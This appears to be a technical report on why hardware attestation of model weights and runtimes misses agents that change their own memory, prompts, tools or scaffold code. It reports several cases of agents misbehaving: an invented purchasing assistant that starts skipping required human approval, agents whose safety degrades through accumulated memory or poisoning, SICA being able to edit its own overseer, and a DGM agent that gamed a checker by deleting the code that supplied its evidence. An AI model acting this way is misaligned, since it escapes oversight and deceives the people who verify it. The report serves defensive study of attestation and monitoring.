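# Self-modification that never touches attested weights or binaries

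## What attestation proves and what an AI agent is made of

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. The signing key sits in protected hardware, so the distant party does not have to trust the operator's word. A hospital can use attestation to send patient records only to servers in a known state, and a bank can use it to reject machines that fail the check.

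An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment service and keeping notes from one session to the next. Agents now run on attested hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders on confidential computing, the family of technologies that includes attestation. In the survey, 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it, with agent workloads among the reported uses.

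An agent can change how it behaves by writing to its memory, instructions or tools, without changing a byte of the model or the program that runs it. An attestation report that covers only the model and the program looks the same before and after such a change. How much this weakness matters, and what a better report would contain, depends on exactly what the hardware signs and which parts of an agent shape its behaviour.

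### Hashes and protected hardware

Attestation relies on the cryptographic hash, a function that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Intel's attestation hardware uses SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long whether the input is a one-line note or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one byte gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different input with the same hash as a given one. A measurement is a hash that trusted hardware or software takes of a component, for comparison with an expected value.

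A matching measurement shows only that the bytes are the expected bytes. If the approved file contains a bug, every machine with that file still passes. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more loosely, to include technical assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. Hardware attestation does not provide these assurances.

The measured software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents can appear in an attestation report. The TEE's memory cannot be read or altered by the host, which is the whole surrounding system, including its operating system and the cloud company's administrators. The hardware encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

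Forough and colleagues compare six TEE platforms, which differ in how much they protect. Intel SGX protects selected parts of one application, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 can extend the protection to GPU memory. They find that TEEs protecting a whole virtual machine are better suited to a full agent service, which can run inside one with little rewriting, though the user then has to trust more code.

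Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) is a good example because its specification is public and detailed. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a special software module runs between the host and the guest (the protected virtual machine) and keeps them apart. That module also takes the measurements.

### From launch to signed report

In Intel's (2025) specification for the module, the host builds the guest page by page, and the module updates a running hash with the contents of the initial pages. When the host declares the build complete, the module finalizes the hash. The result is the launch measurement, and nothing can extend it after that point, according to *Attestation Report*, a guide to the format by the software vendor enclaive.

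The launch measurement covers the guest's initial pages, which typically hold a virtual BIOS and some blank space for working memory. Most of the guest's code and data loads later, so the measuring has to continue from the BIOS up to the model file. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the usual solution as a chain of layers. Read-only firmware hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating-system kernel, and the kernel can hash an application. Normally no layer vouches for itself, and the manufacturer vouches for the bottom one because nothing below it could measure it. In an AI system, the chain can end with the runtime image, which loads the weights and runs the model, and the weights file.

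Next comes the request. The party that wants evidence sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Software in the guest passes the nonce to the module, which returns a structure with these contents:

- the launch measurement and the initial configuration
- the current values of the runtime registers, which record what loaded after launch
- the security versions of the processor and of the module
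- the value that the caller supplied.

Intel expects the caller-supplied value to typically be a public key that the other party can use to open a secure channel to this particular guest. Hashing the key and the nonce together lets one field serve both purposes. The module's structure includes an authentication code made with a key that only the processor can use, so at first only the same machine can check it. On most deployments, a separate component called the quoting enclave checks the code and then signs the contents with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed statement is the attestation report, and anyone with the certificates can check it from anywhere.

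Birkholz and colleagues divide the work that follows among three roles. The attester, which other writers call the prover, is the machine that produces the report. The verifier checks the signature and compares each measurement with a reference value, the approved hash, which usually comes from whoever made the component. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides what to do with it, such as releasing a decryption key or refusing an order. One organisation can hold two of these roles. The architecture also allows the verifier to accept a range of values or any member of an approved set, which will matter for components that have no single correct content.

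The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier, keeps it, and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to the verifier. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience if the machine stays as it was at launch, but if the machine changes every day, a passport describes it as it was on the day of issue.

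The nonce solves only part of this problem. A report that contains the nonce was signed after the nonce was created, so it is not a replay of last month's report, but the values in it may be much older than the signature. For example, a report signed in June with a June nonce may contain a launch measurement from March. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that stores its boot-time values until it has a network connection and a nonce, and they leave it to the signer to make sure that the values still hold. They add that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces the report, and that no protocol removes this race. A designer can only make the window as short as the relying party requires.

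### Runtime registers and the extend rule

A launch measurement cannot follow anything that happens after launch. For that, TDX has four runtime registers. The Linux kernel documentation lists them as files that guest software can both read and write, with the peculiarity that a write does not replace the old value. It extends it:

R_new = H(R_old || H(event))

The event is whatever the software records, such as the contents of a file it is about to load. The double bar means the hardware module joins two strings end to end before hashing them. Each register starts at zero.

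If the software loads file a and then file b, the register ends at H(H(0 || H(a)) || H(b)). If it loads b first, the register ends at H(H(0 || H(b)) || H(a)). The outer hash has different inputs in the two cases, so the results differ, and the final value determines both the order and the content of the events.

The same construction prevents an attacker from undoing an entry. To remove b, the attacker would have to find an event x for which H(R || H(x)) equals the register's value before b, which means inverting the hash function. No instruction sets the register to a chosen value. A restart returns it to zero, but the new guest then has to rebuild its whole record from the first event.

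A register value alone is 48 random-looking bytes, so the attester also keeps an ordinary log of the events. The verifier replays the log by starting at zero, extending with each entry in turn, and checking whether the result equals the register value in the signed report. The log needs no special protection against tampering, because deleting, inserting or reordering an entry changes the result.

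The guest's own software controls what gets extended into the registers, so an event it never submits leaves no trace. Software that later becomes malicious can stop recording new events, though it cannot remove those already recorded. Also, not every platform has such registers. Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX*, a page by another vendor, describes them as possibly the most notable difference from AMD SEV, where reflecting later state takes more effort in software.

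### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls. Text goes in, text comes out, and the next call starts from the same weights as the one before. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in code and files that carry information forward. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent at time t as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)

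Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Σ (sigma) for everything around them. p is the prompt, which holds the standing instructions. m is the memory, which holds what the agent has stored and the rules for storing and retrieving it. T is the set of tools and the way to call each one, and g is the remaining control code, such as the code that schedules steps or enforces a safety limit.

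Ren and colleagues call the whole of Σ the scaffold. A narrower definition works better for attestation, where the scaffold is only the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and decides when to call it again. Some of this code ships inside the runtime image, so the image's hash covers it. The agent state is everything besides weights and runtime that shapes behaviour: prompts, memory, retrievable documents, tools, and any scaffold code and settings that can change after launch.

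An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights, θ, and its state, Σ. Ren and colleagues express this as a policy, π_(θ,Σ)(action | X_t), which gives the probability of each action in the current context X_t. Changing one line of the prompt can change these probabilities substantially, even when θ and the request stay the same.

The context X_t should be kept separate from Σ_t because it changes constantly and most of its changes are of no interest. It consists of the conversation so far, half-finished plans and the model's internal caches, and the system typically discards it when the task ends. A user who asks for short answers has changed X. If the agent then writes "this user prefers short answers" to its memory file, it has changed Σ, and every later session starts from a slightly different agent. A change counts as a change to Σ if it survives the end of the task and affects how the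 agent handles later inputs. This distinction is less clear when a single session runs for weeks, because its context outlives many tasks, and a designer would do well to treat that context as state.

For a lasting change outside the weights, Ren and colleagues write:

Σ_(t+1) = IMPROVE(Σ_(1:t); S_t), and θ_(t+1) = θ_t

S_t is a signal from the agent's own activity, such as a test result, a critique of its last attempt or a proposed edit. Σ_(1:t) is the history of earlier states, which the procedure may use. The second equation causes trouble for attestation because the update leaves the weights, and therefore their hash, unchanged.

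Despite its name, IMPROVE does not guarantee an improvement. A harmful note satisfies both equations as well as a useful one does, and a hash does not show whether a note is harmful or useful. The broader term, self-modification without weight change, covers any lasting change an agent makes to its own agent state that alters its later behaviour. An engineer who edits the prompt file also changes the agent state, but that is ordinary maintenance in which the agent had no part.

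Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining, yet able to alter an agent's behaviour substantially. They also point out that the changes stay explicit, in prompts, notes or routing rules that a person can open and inspect, whereas training absorbs a lesson into the weights. That explicitness helps anyone designing an attestation scheme, since software can hash a file of notes as easily as a program once someone decides to include it.

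Deciding which file to include is harder, because the same change can take several forms. Ren and colleagues define a skill as a reusable update that the agent keeps, which can be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control code or the weights. A rule about who approves a purchase, for example, could be stored in any of the five.

The TEE's isolation keeps the host from altering the agent's notes while they are in protected memory, but it does not put them in the attestation report or stop the agent from rewriting them. The isolation also ends at the edge of the guest. Intel states that the base TDX design has no specific mechanism for trusted input and output, so the guest's software must use cryptography to protect whatever it writes to a disk. Forough and colleagues note that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of an agent, and they place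 outside storage and external tools beyond the boundary or only partly within it.

### A purchasing assistant

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A company runs a purchasing assistant in a TEE. The assistant reads staff requests, compares offers and places orders. Company policy requires a second person to approve each order. The company's bank is the relying party, and it accepts payment instructions only after a verifier has approved the assistant's attestation report.

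| Part | Contents on day 1 | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | One file of weights | θ |
| Runtime image | One image, with the original control code inside | g, for the control code |
| Prompt file | Standing instructions, including the approval policy | p |
| Memory file | Empty; gains 15 notes a day | m |
| Document index | 12,000 documents, such as contracts and price lists | m |
| Tools | Six | T |

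The attestation report contains measurements of the model file and the runtime image, and the verifier has one reference value for each. On day 1, both measurements match their reference values.

By the end of day 9 the memory file holds 135 notes. In one of them, written that day, the assistant recorded that a certain supplier needs no second approval. Perhaps a manager let three of that supplier's orders through without one and the assistant generalised, or perhaps the supplier suggested it in an e-mail. On day 10 an employee asks for an order from this supplier. The scaffold finds the note and adds it to the model's input, and the model places the order without asking anyone. The memory m has changed since day 1, but the weights θ are exactly the same.

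On day 12 the assistant writes a script that places orders. Before then, each order took several steps with a call to the model between them, and the model could have stopped at any of those calls to ask for approval. Now one call to the script runs all the steps. The script is a skill in the sense of Ren and colleagues, stored this time in T, so the assistant now has a seventh tool, which no one at the company wrote or reviewed.

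The bank sends a new nonce that evening. The report comes back with a valid signature and the same two measurements as on day 1, so the verifier approves it. The measurements are unchanged because neither the note nor the script is part of the model file or the runtime image.

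## Tracing changes through memory and retrieved documents

The purchasing assistant wrote its note about the supplier on day 9, and the note changed an order on day 10. The approved runtime worked as designed between those two events.

### From an episode to a decision

Suppose the note came from the manager who let three orders through. Each order leaves an episode, the record of one task's messages, tool calls and results. When a task ends, the scaffold sends the model this record with a prompt to note anything worth keeping. After the third order, the model's input also includes its notes on the first two, and it outputs a note that this supplier needs no second approval. The scaffold appends this note to the memory file.

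Many agents keep mainly the episodes that earned good feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save "successful" episodes to long-term memory and later retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. Success is a weak filter in this case. The shortcut counts as a success because the three orders went through quickly and nobody complained.

The note then has no effect until the scaffold fetches it, often by similarity search. An embedding model turns each note into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a request arrives, the scaffold turns it into a vector q and scores every note vector n:

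score(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The scaffold adds the highest-scoring notes to the model's input. If it adds five, the model receives 5 of the 135 notes on day 10. A request about another supplier may not retrieve the day-9 note, in which case the assistant asks for approval as it did on day 1. A tester who tried only such requests would conclude that nothing had changed. Using a different embedding model, or retrieving ten notes instead of five, also changes what the model receives, even when every note stays the same.

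Some agents load memory from a file instead of searching for it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent platform that runs in the user's computing environment and keeps memory in plain text files that the agent reads and writes directly. A note in such a file reaches the model every time the agent loads the file, whether or not the note is relevant to the request.

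Al-Tawaha and colleagues write the final step, for either design, as

y ~ π(· | x, r_a(x, ℓ))

where x is the new request, ℓ is the number of past interactions, and r_a(x, ℓ) is the text that memory design a returns for that request. The response y comes from the model π, which stays the same throughout. As ℓ grows, only the retrieved text changes.

### Documents as a second route

The assistant's 12,000 documents reach the model through the same kind of search, but many more people can change them. Staff upload contracts, and suppliers send new price lists. The assistant may also save its own documents to the index, such as a comparison of suppliers. When a later search returns that comparison with a signed contract, the model may treat its own earlier guess as a company record.

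*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical naval system. The system maintains a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next, but does not mark which parts are observations and which are its own inferences, so the relieving officer cannot tell how far to rely on it. Because the software version has not changed, current practice does not call for a new test, and the old test results go out of date unnoticed.

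Richard and colleagues point out that a model may read retrieved text as data or as an instruction, so checking the text's format or permitted values does not establish that it is safe. A correctly formatted price list can still contain a sentence that the model follows as if the company had written it.

| Store | Where the data usually lives | Who can write to it | After a restart | How a change would show |
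|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | A disk attached to the protected machine | The agent; also the host, though cryptographic checks can expose a foreign edit | Survives | A new file hash; a person can read the difference |
| Searchable store of notes | A database, often on another server | The agent and the database's administrators | Survives if the database saves to disk | New hashes of the notes, the embedding model or the search settings |
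| Document index | Shared storage or a search service | Staff, suppliers who send files, sometimes the agent | Survives | A document's hash at retrieval differs from its hash at indexing |
| Live web page | Someone else's server | Its owner | Independent of the agent | Only in a saved copy or hash of what the agent received |

Some agent memories stay fixed during use, while others keep changing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares Agent Workflow Memory, which collects its experience beforehand and does not update it during use, with ReasoningBank, which keeps learning as it works. A verifier can hold a reference value for Agent Workflow Memory's stored experience, as it does for the weights, but a reference value for ReasoningBank's memory is obsolete after the next task.

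### What memory adds to task performance

Researchers isolate the effect of memory by running the same model with and without it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) is a test in which agents must discover how scrambled tools work, sometimes while the tools keep changing. Some agents had a persistent memory where they could log their discoveries. In the most unstable condition, memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 0.20 to 0.50, while the average gain across models was 0.09.

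*Magnolia* (2026) compares runs of a computational chemistry agent with and without a memory system. On one configuration task, two runs without it passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with it passed all 10. In a third arm, the researchers pasted the decisive facts into the prompt to distinguish a model that lacked the facts from one that could not use them. They derived the answer keys from the memory store itself, so the test favours the agent that has the store. The results still show how much of an agent's competence can sit outside the weights. *Magnolia* also reports that errors in the store carry over into later work, and that correcting the store repairs the behaviour with no change to the agent or model.

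### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement in an unintended, harmful direction. They tested four routes: retraining the model, accumulating memory, creating or importing tools, and rearranging the workflow. They found that safety declined on all four, including the three that don't change the weights.

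Their first memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and distilled its attempts to fix them into strategies that served as its memory. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, once without the strategies and once with them in its input. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies led to neither refusals nor successful attacks.

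In a second experiment, on shortcuts, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new query. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before, although it now worked against the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent whose reassurance had earned good feedback in the past suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without a memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment shows how models respond to such a memory but not how often an agent would build one up itself.

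They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds, and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. The agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable claim, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten queries per check is a small sample, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its abruptness still matters for attestation, because if one entry can change behaviour more than the previous fifty rounds did, the amount of changed text is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, and a check every few weeks can come long after the entry that caused the change.

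To reduce the problem, the researchers told the models to treat memories as references, not rules. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe responses in the shortcut cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. On both measures, the agents still did much worse than they did without memory.

### Memory-free and neutral controls

In the SE-Agent comparison, the agent with memory had more text in its input than the agent without. Long inputs can distract a model whatever they contain, so the comparison doesn't show whether the memory's content or its length made the difference. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave models professional tasks under three conditions: no memory, neutral memories of the user's private life, and private memories that reveal a trait such as impatience or thrift. One user,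 for instance, likes to skim novels, which should have no bearing on whether the agent runs a quick or a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

Each of the 105 scenarios has a set P* of settings that matter for the task. D_c is the subset that flips to a worse value under memory condition c, compared with the run without memory, which gives a degradation rate of

r_c = |D_c| / |P*|

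Across eight models, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait-revealing ones. Most of the damage therefore came from the memories' content. Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures measure susceptibility under bad conditions, not how often the problem occurs in normal use.

In one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also identified the direction in which an explicit instruction, such as to be thrifty in every tool call, shifts the model's internal activity. They then took 66 calls in which a memory had led the model to choose the wrong setting and pushed the activity in the opposite direction, which restored the correct setting in 49 of them. So in this model, a remark about the user's habits worked much like an instruction. A designer who measures the prompt file but leaves out the memory file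 because it holds only data would be relying on a distinction between data and instructions that the model does not reliably make.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether the risk grows as memory fills up. Counting violations over time is not enough to answer this. When they ran an e-mail agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the messages themselves were becoming more sensitive. So they held the test requests fixed. For each length ℓ they reset the agent, replayed the first ℓ interactions to rebuild its memory, and ran the same 40 requests against a read-only copy. They counted a violation only if three conditions held:

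- the response with memory was unsafe
- the response without memory was safe
- the unsafe content could be traced to the retrieved text.

With designs that search widely and keep entries for a long time, the violation rate typically rose as memory grew, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5 in simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office. With a design that favours recent entries, the rate stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers measured these rates on requests they chose because those requests had caused trouble in a pilot run. A random sample of requests showed the same rise, but at lower rates. The trend remained when the researchers shuffled past interactions, though it was considerably weaker for one design. Shuffling a history completely changes its hash, so two memories that look unrelated to a verifier may carry much the same risk.

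Results from OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, make it harder to judge memory entries one at a time. The agent had already saved a note describing an unsafe workflow, and the researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, routine material around it, from none to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed credentials more often as the harmless material grew. A note that looked tolerable in a short memory file may therefore become more dangerous as the file grows, even if nobody edits the note.

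*The Memory Trap* (2026) studies the case closest to the purchasing assistant. Agents that remembered a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later acted in high-stakes tasks without checking first. No attacker was involved, and agents failed both when writing the memory and when using it. The tests covered mostly one model family and fairly short scenarios.

Added memory does not always have a large effect. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a two-sentence edit to an agent's self-description produced answers with an edit distance, a measure of textual change, of 0.73 to 0.77 from the unedited agent's. Adding 50 memory items to the edited agent increased the distance only slightly, to between 0.75 and 0.83. This is weak evidence that memory is harmless, because the first edit left little room for further change and edit distance measures wording, not safety. But it does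 suggest that the number of memory entries is a poor guide to their influence.

### Drift and poisoning

The harmful memories in these experiments came from routine work or from researchers imitating it. An outsider can also plant content to steer an agent, which is known as poisoning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the general path, in which hostile content from an external source affects the agent's reasoning, persists in its memory, and later leads to an unauthorised action. On *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for contaminated memories, agents scored significantly higher on safety when they worked without memory.

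For attestation, it is useful to classify changes by how they entered. An in-band change comes through the agent's normal operation, such as when the agent writes itself a note. An out-of-band change bypasses that operation, such as when a host edits a stored file. Drift from the agent's own experience is in-band. Poisoning can be either, since an outsider may tamper with the store (out-of-band) or send a document that the agent reads and summarises (in-band).

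Checking a hash of the memory file against a log of the agent's own writes can reveal an out-of-band change, because the file then contains something the agent never wrote. This check cannot distinguish drift from in-band poisoning. If the supplier's e-mail had prompted the day-9 note, the assistant could have written the same sentence by the same process, and the file would then have had the same hash.

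Drift and poisoning also interact. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation, MemoryDojo, in which adding harmless interactions changed how often poisoned content reached later tasks. A memory store that has passed a poisoning test may therefore respond differently after another month of harmless use.

### How summaries hide their sources

An investigator needs the episodes behind the day-9 note to find out whether it came from the manager or the supplier. Memory systems often discard the link between a note and its episodes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "context collapse" for cases where an agent condenses its logs into general rules and drops the dates and sources.

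The loss is hard to reverse because many histories can lead to the same summary. "This supplier needs no second approval" could summarise three approvals, one e-mail or a misunderstanding, and its wording doesn't show which. Each round of summarising widens the search. If every summary combines ten entries from the level below, a rule at the third level rests on 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 episodes, any of which may have supplied the decisive detail.

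A summary can also contain a claim that appears in none of its sources. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a case in which one e-mail listed an employee's severance payment as £15,000 and another listed a second employee's as £25,000. The agent's summary gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. An investigator searching the e-mails for that figure would not find it.

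The scope of a belief can widen in the same way. Dabas and colleagues found that memory frameworks often store a personal preference as a general directive without its original context, so the model lacks the information to recognise when the preference is irrelevant. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) locates the safety problem at the point where experience becomes a reusable strategy, because that step can change the origin, authority and scope of what the agent knows. The purchasing assistant took that step when it turned three of a manager's decisions into a rule that nobody at the company had issued.

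Deleting the original entry may not undo such a rule, because summaries of that entry remain. Adding a correction is not fully reliable either. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examined 306 questions for which the model received the right evidence. The model failed on 36, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of these it had lost track of how the facts had changed.

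A designer can make memory changes traceable by storing each entry with its date, its source and the hashes of the entries it summarises, and by making the scaffold preserve these links in every later summary. An investigator could then trace a rule back to the episodes it came from and find other rules based on the same episodes. The scaffold has to record these links from the first write, because hashing the finished memory file cannot restore them.

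## Tracing changes through self-written prompts, tools and scaffold code

Notes and documents change an agent by adding text to the model's input. An agent that can write to its own files can also rewrite its standing instructions, add tools, or edit the scaffold that runs it. An instruction has an effect only if the model follows it. A tool can carry out several steps without a model call between them. Scaffold code has the broadest effect because it determines what the model receives, which tools it can call, and which checks run on its output.

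Researchers automate all three kinds of change with roughly the same loop:

1. Attempt: the agent works on a set of tasks, and the scaffold saves the logs and scores.
2. Diagnosis: a model receives the logs and proposes an improvement.
3. Edit: the agent writes the improvement into its own files.
4. Test: the edited agent works on the tasks again.
5. Selection: a rule uses the scores to choose which version to keep or edit next.

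The weights stay the same throughout, so comparing scores before and after shows what the edits contributed.

### Rewriting instructions

Automatic prompt optimisation edits only the instructions. Ren and colleagues group the methods by how they arrive at each edit, with some using a numerical score and others using written criticism. Evolutionary methods keep a population of competing prompts. In "textual gradient" methods, a model writes down how the prompt should change, and this text plays the role of the gradient that a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight.

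Suppose the company in the purchasing example lets the assistant edit its own prompt file. The company scores each version on 20 test orders, with one point for each correct order placed within an hour. The original prompt scores 14 because six orders are still waiting for a second approval after an hour. The diagnosis step identifies the wait as the problem, and the assistant adds a line that exempts repeat orders from approval. The new version scores 19, so the selection rule keeps it. The test doesn't check whether the assistant asked for approval, so skipping that step doesn't lower the score.

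The edit can also be in a skill file, which some agents keep to hold instructions for one type of task. The scaffold loads a skill file only when such a task comes up, so an inspector who reads only the main prompt will not see those instructions.

A short piece of text can have a large effect on an agent's performance. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent on 50 software bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent fixed 64% of them when its initial prompt told it to create its own tools, and 76% when the scaffold also added a brief reminder after every step. Some of the six extra fixes may be luck, and this was not self-modification, because the researchers wrote the reminder. But an agent with write access to its prompt could add a similar one.

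### Writing a tool and calling it later

Live-SWE-agent, the agent in that test, starts with about 100 lines of scaffold code and one tool, the command line. At each step the model outputs either a command or a new script, and later commands can run the script. One script replaced text in files and printed a warning when it couldn't find the text. The standard command for this job, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so the agent may continue as if it had made the edit. Another script, which the agent needed for one bug, displayed files in MARC, a format for library catalogues.

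The whole loop here happens within a single task. The reminder after each step prompts the diagnosis, the script is the edit, and the next few commands test it, but no rule chooses between versions.

Xia and colleagues ran the same scaffold with and without tool creation on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. With tool creation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.4% of the problems instead of 70.6%, or 24 more, and three other models gained about 3 percentage points each. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50-problem subset because it often got stuck in a loop. Tool creation can thus help or hurt depending on the model, so a verifier has to consider the agent state and the weights together.

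Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends, so they are part of the context and not the agent state. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones as skills for later tasks. With that small change, a script written for one bug would become a lasting part of the agent state, like the order-placing script that the purchasing assistant kept on day 12.

### Editing the scaffold

A scaffold is a program, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold as it would edit any other program. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that does this. After each round of tests, the best version so far examines the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and writes it into the code of the next version. The researchers define "best" by a utility:

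U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. If the agent runs out of time, it loses half of U. An agent that solves every problem but spends $10 and almost 300 seconds on each gets about 0.5, the same as an agent that gives up immediately at no cost. U has no term for safety, so an edit that removes a safeguard counts as an improvement if it saves money or time.

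One of SICA's safeguards is an overseer, a separate model process that checks every 30 seconds by default whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can stop it. SICA is allowed to edit the overseer's code, so evidence that the overseer was present at launch does not show that the current version still has it.

SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. The edits helped little in a separate run on mathematics and science questions. One of the underlying models already answered those questions well on its own.

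The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests on coding benchmarks. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. The parent analyses its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. Scores dropped twice along the best agent's line of descent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line.

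Over 80 iterations, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. One edit let the agent replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt with an additional model call. The edits were to Python code, which measurement can miss because an interpreter loads it as data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved scaffold with models that had not been used to evolve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, and o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. If a company had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original scaffold and relied on the weights hash to show that nothing had changed, it would have underestimated the agent's ability by a factor of three.

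| System | What the agent changed | Model during the tests | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools, for one task at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 problems | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| SICA | Prompts, tools and scaffold code | Mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems | 17% | 53% |
| DGM | Tools and scaffold code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 problems | 20.0% | 50.0% |
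| DGM | Tools and scaffold code | o3-mini | Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

These scores are now out of date. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a 100-line scaffold already fixed a larger share of bugs than DGM's best agent had. Newer work also uses harder tasks, such as the 60 from SWE-bench Pro in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). That paper also reuses 50 of DGM's SWE-bench problems, which come from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, a narrow basis for general claims. The Polyglot figures have a different weakness. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that DGM's setup left the hidden tests and solutions in the project history, where a capable agent could look them up, though the older models may not have done so.

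Results in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) allow a rough comparison between repairing scaffold code and retraining the model. HarnessFix, which uses logs to repair scaffold code, raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified from 45.3% to 57.3%. Agent-RLVR, which retrains the model, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 9.4% to 22.4%. The starting scores are too far apart to rank the two methods, but the gains are similar, at 12 and 13 percentage points.

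An agent can also raise its score by tampering with the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without calling any tool. The scaffold inserted markers whenever the model actually called a tool, and a checker looked for imitations of those markers in the model's text. After two edits, one agent reached a perfect score without fixing the fault by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The agent could not see the checker, but it could edit the code that supplied the checker's evidence. A log used for attestation has the same weakness if the agent can edit the code that writes it.

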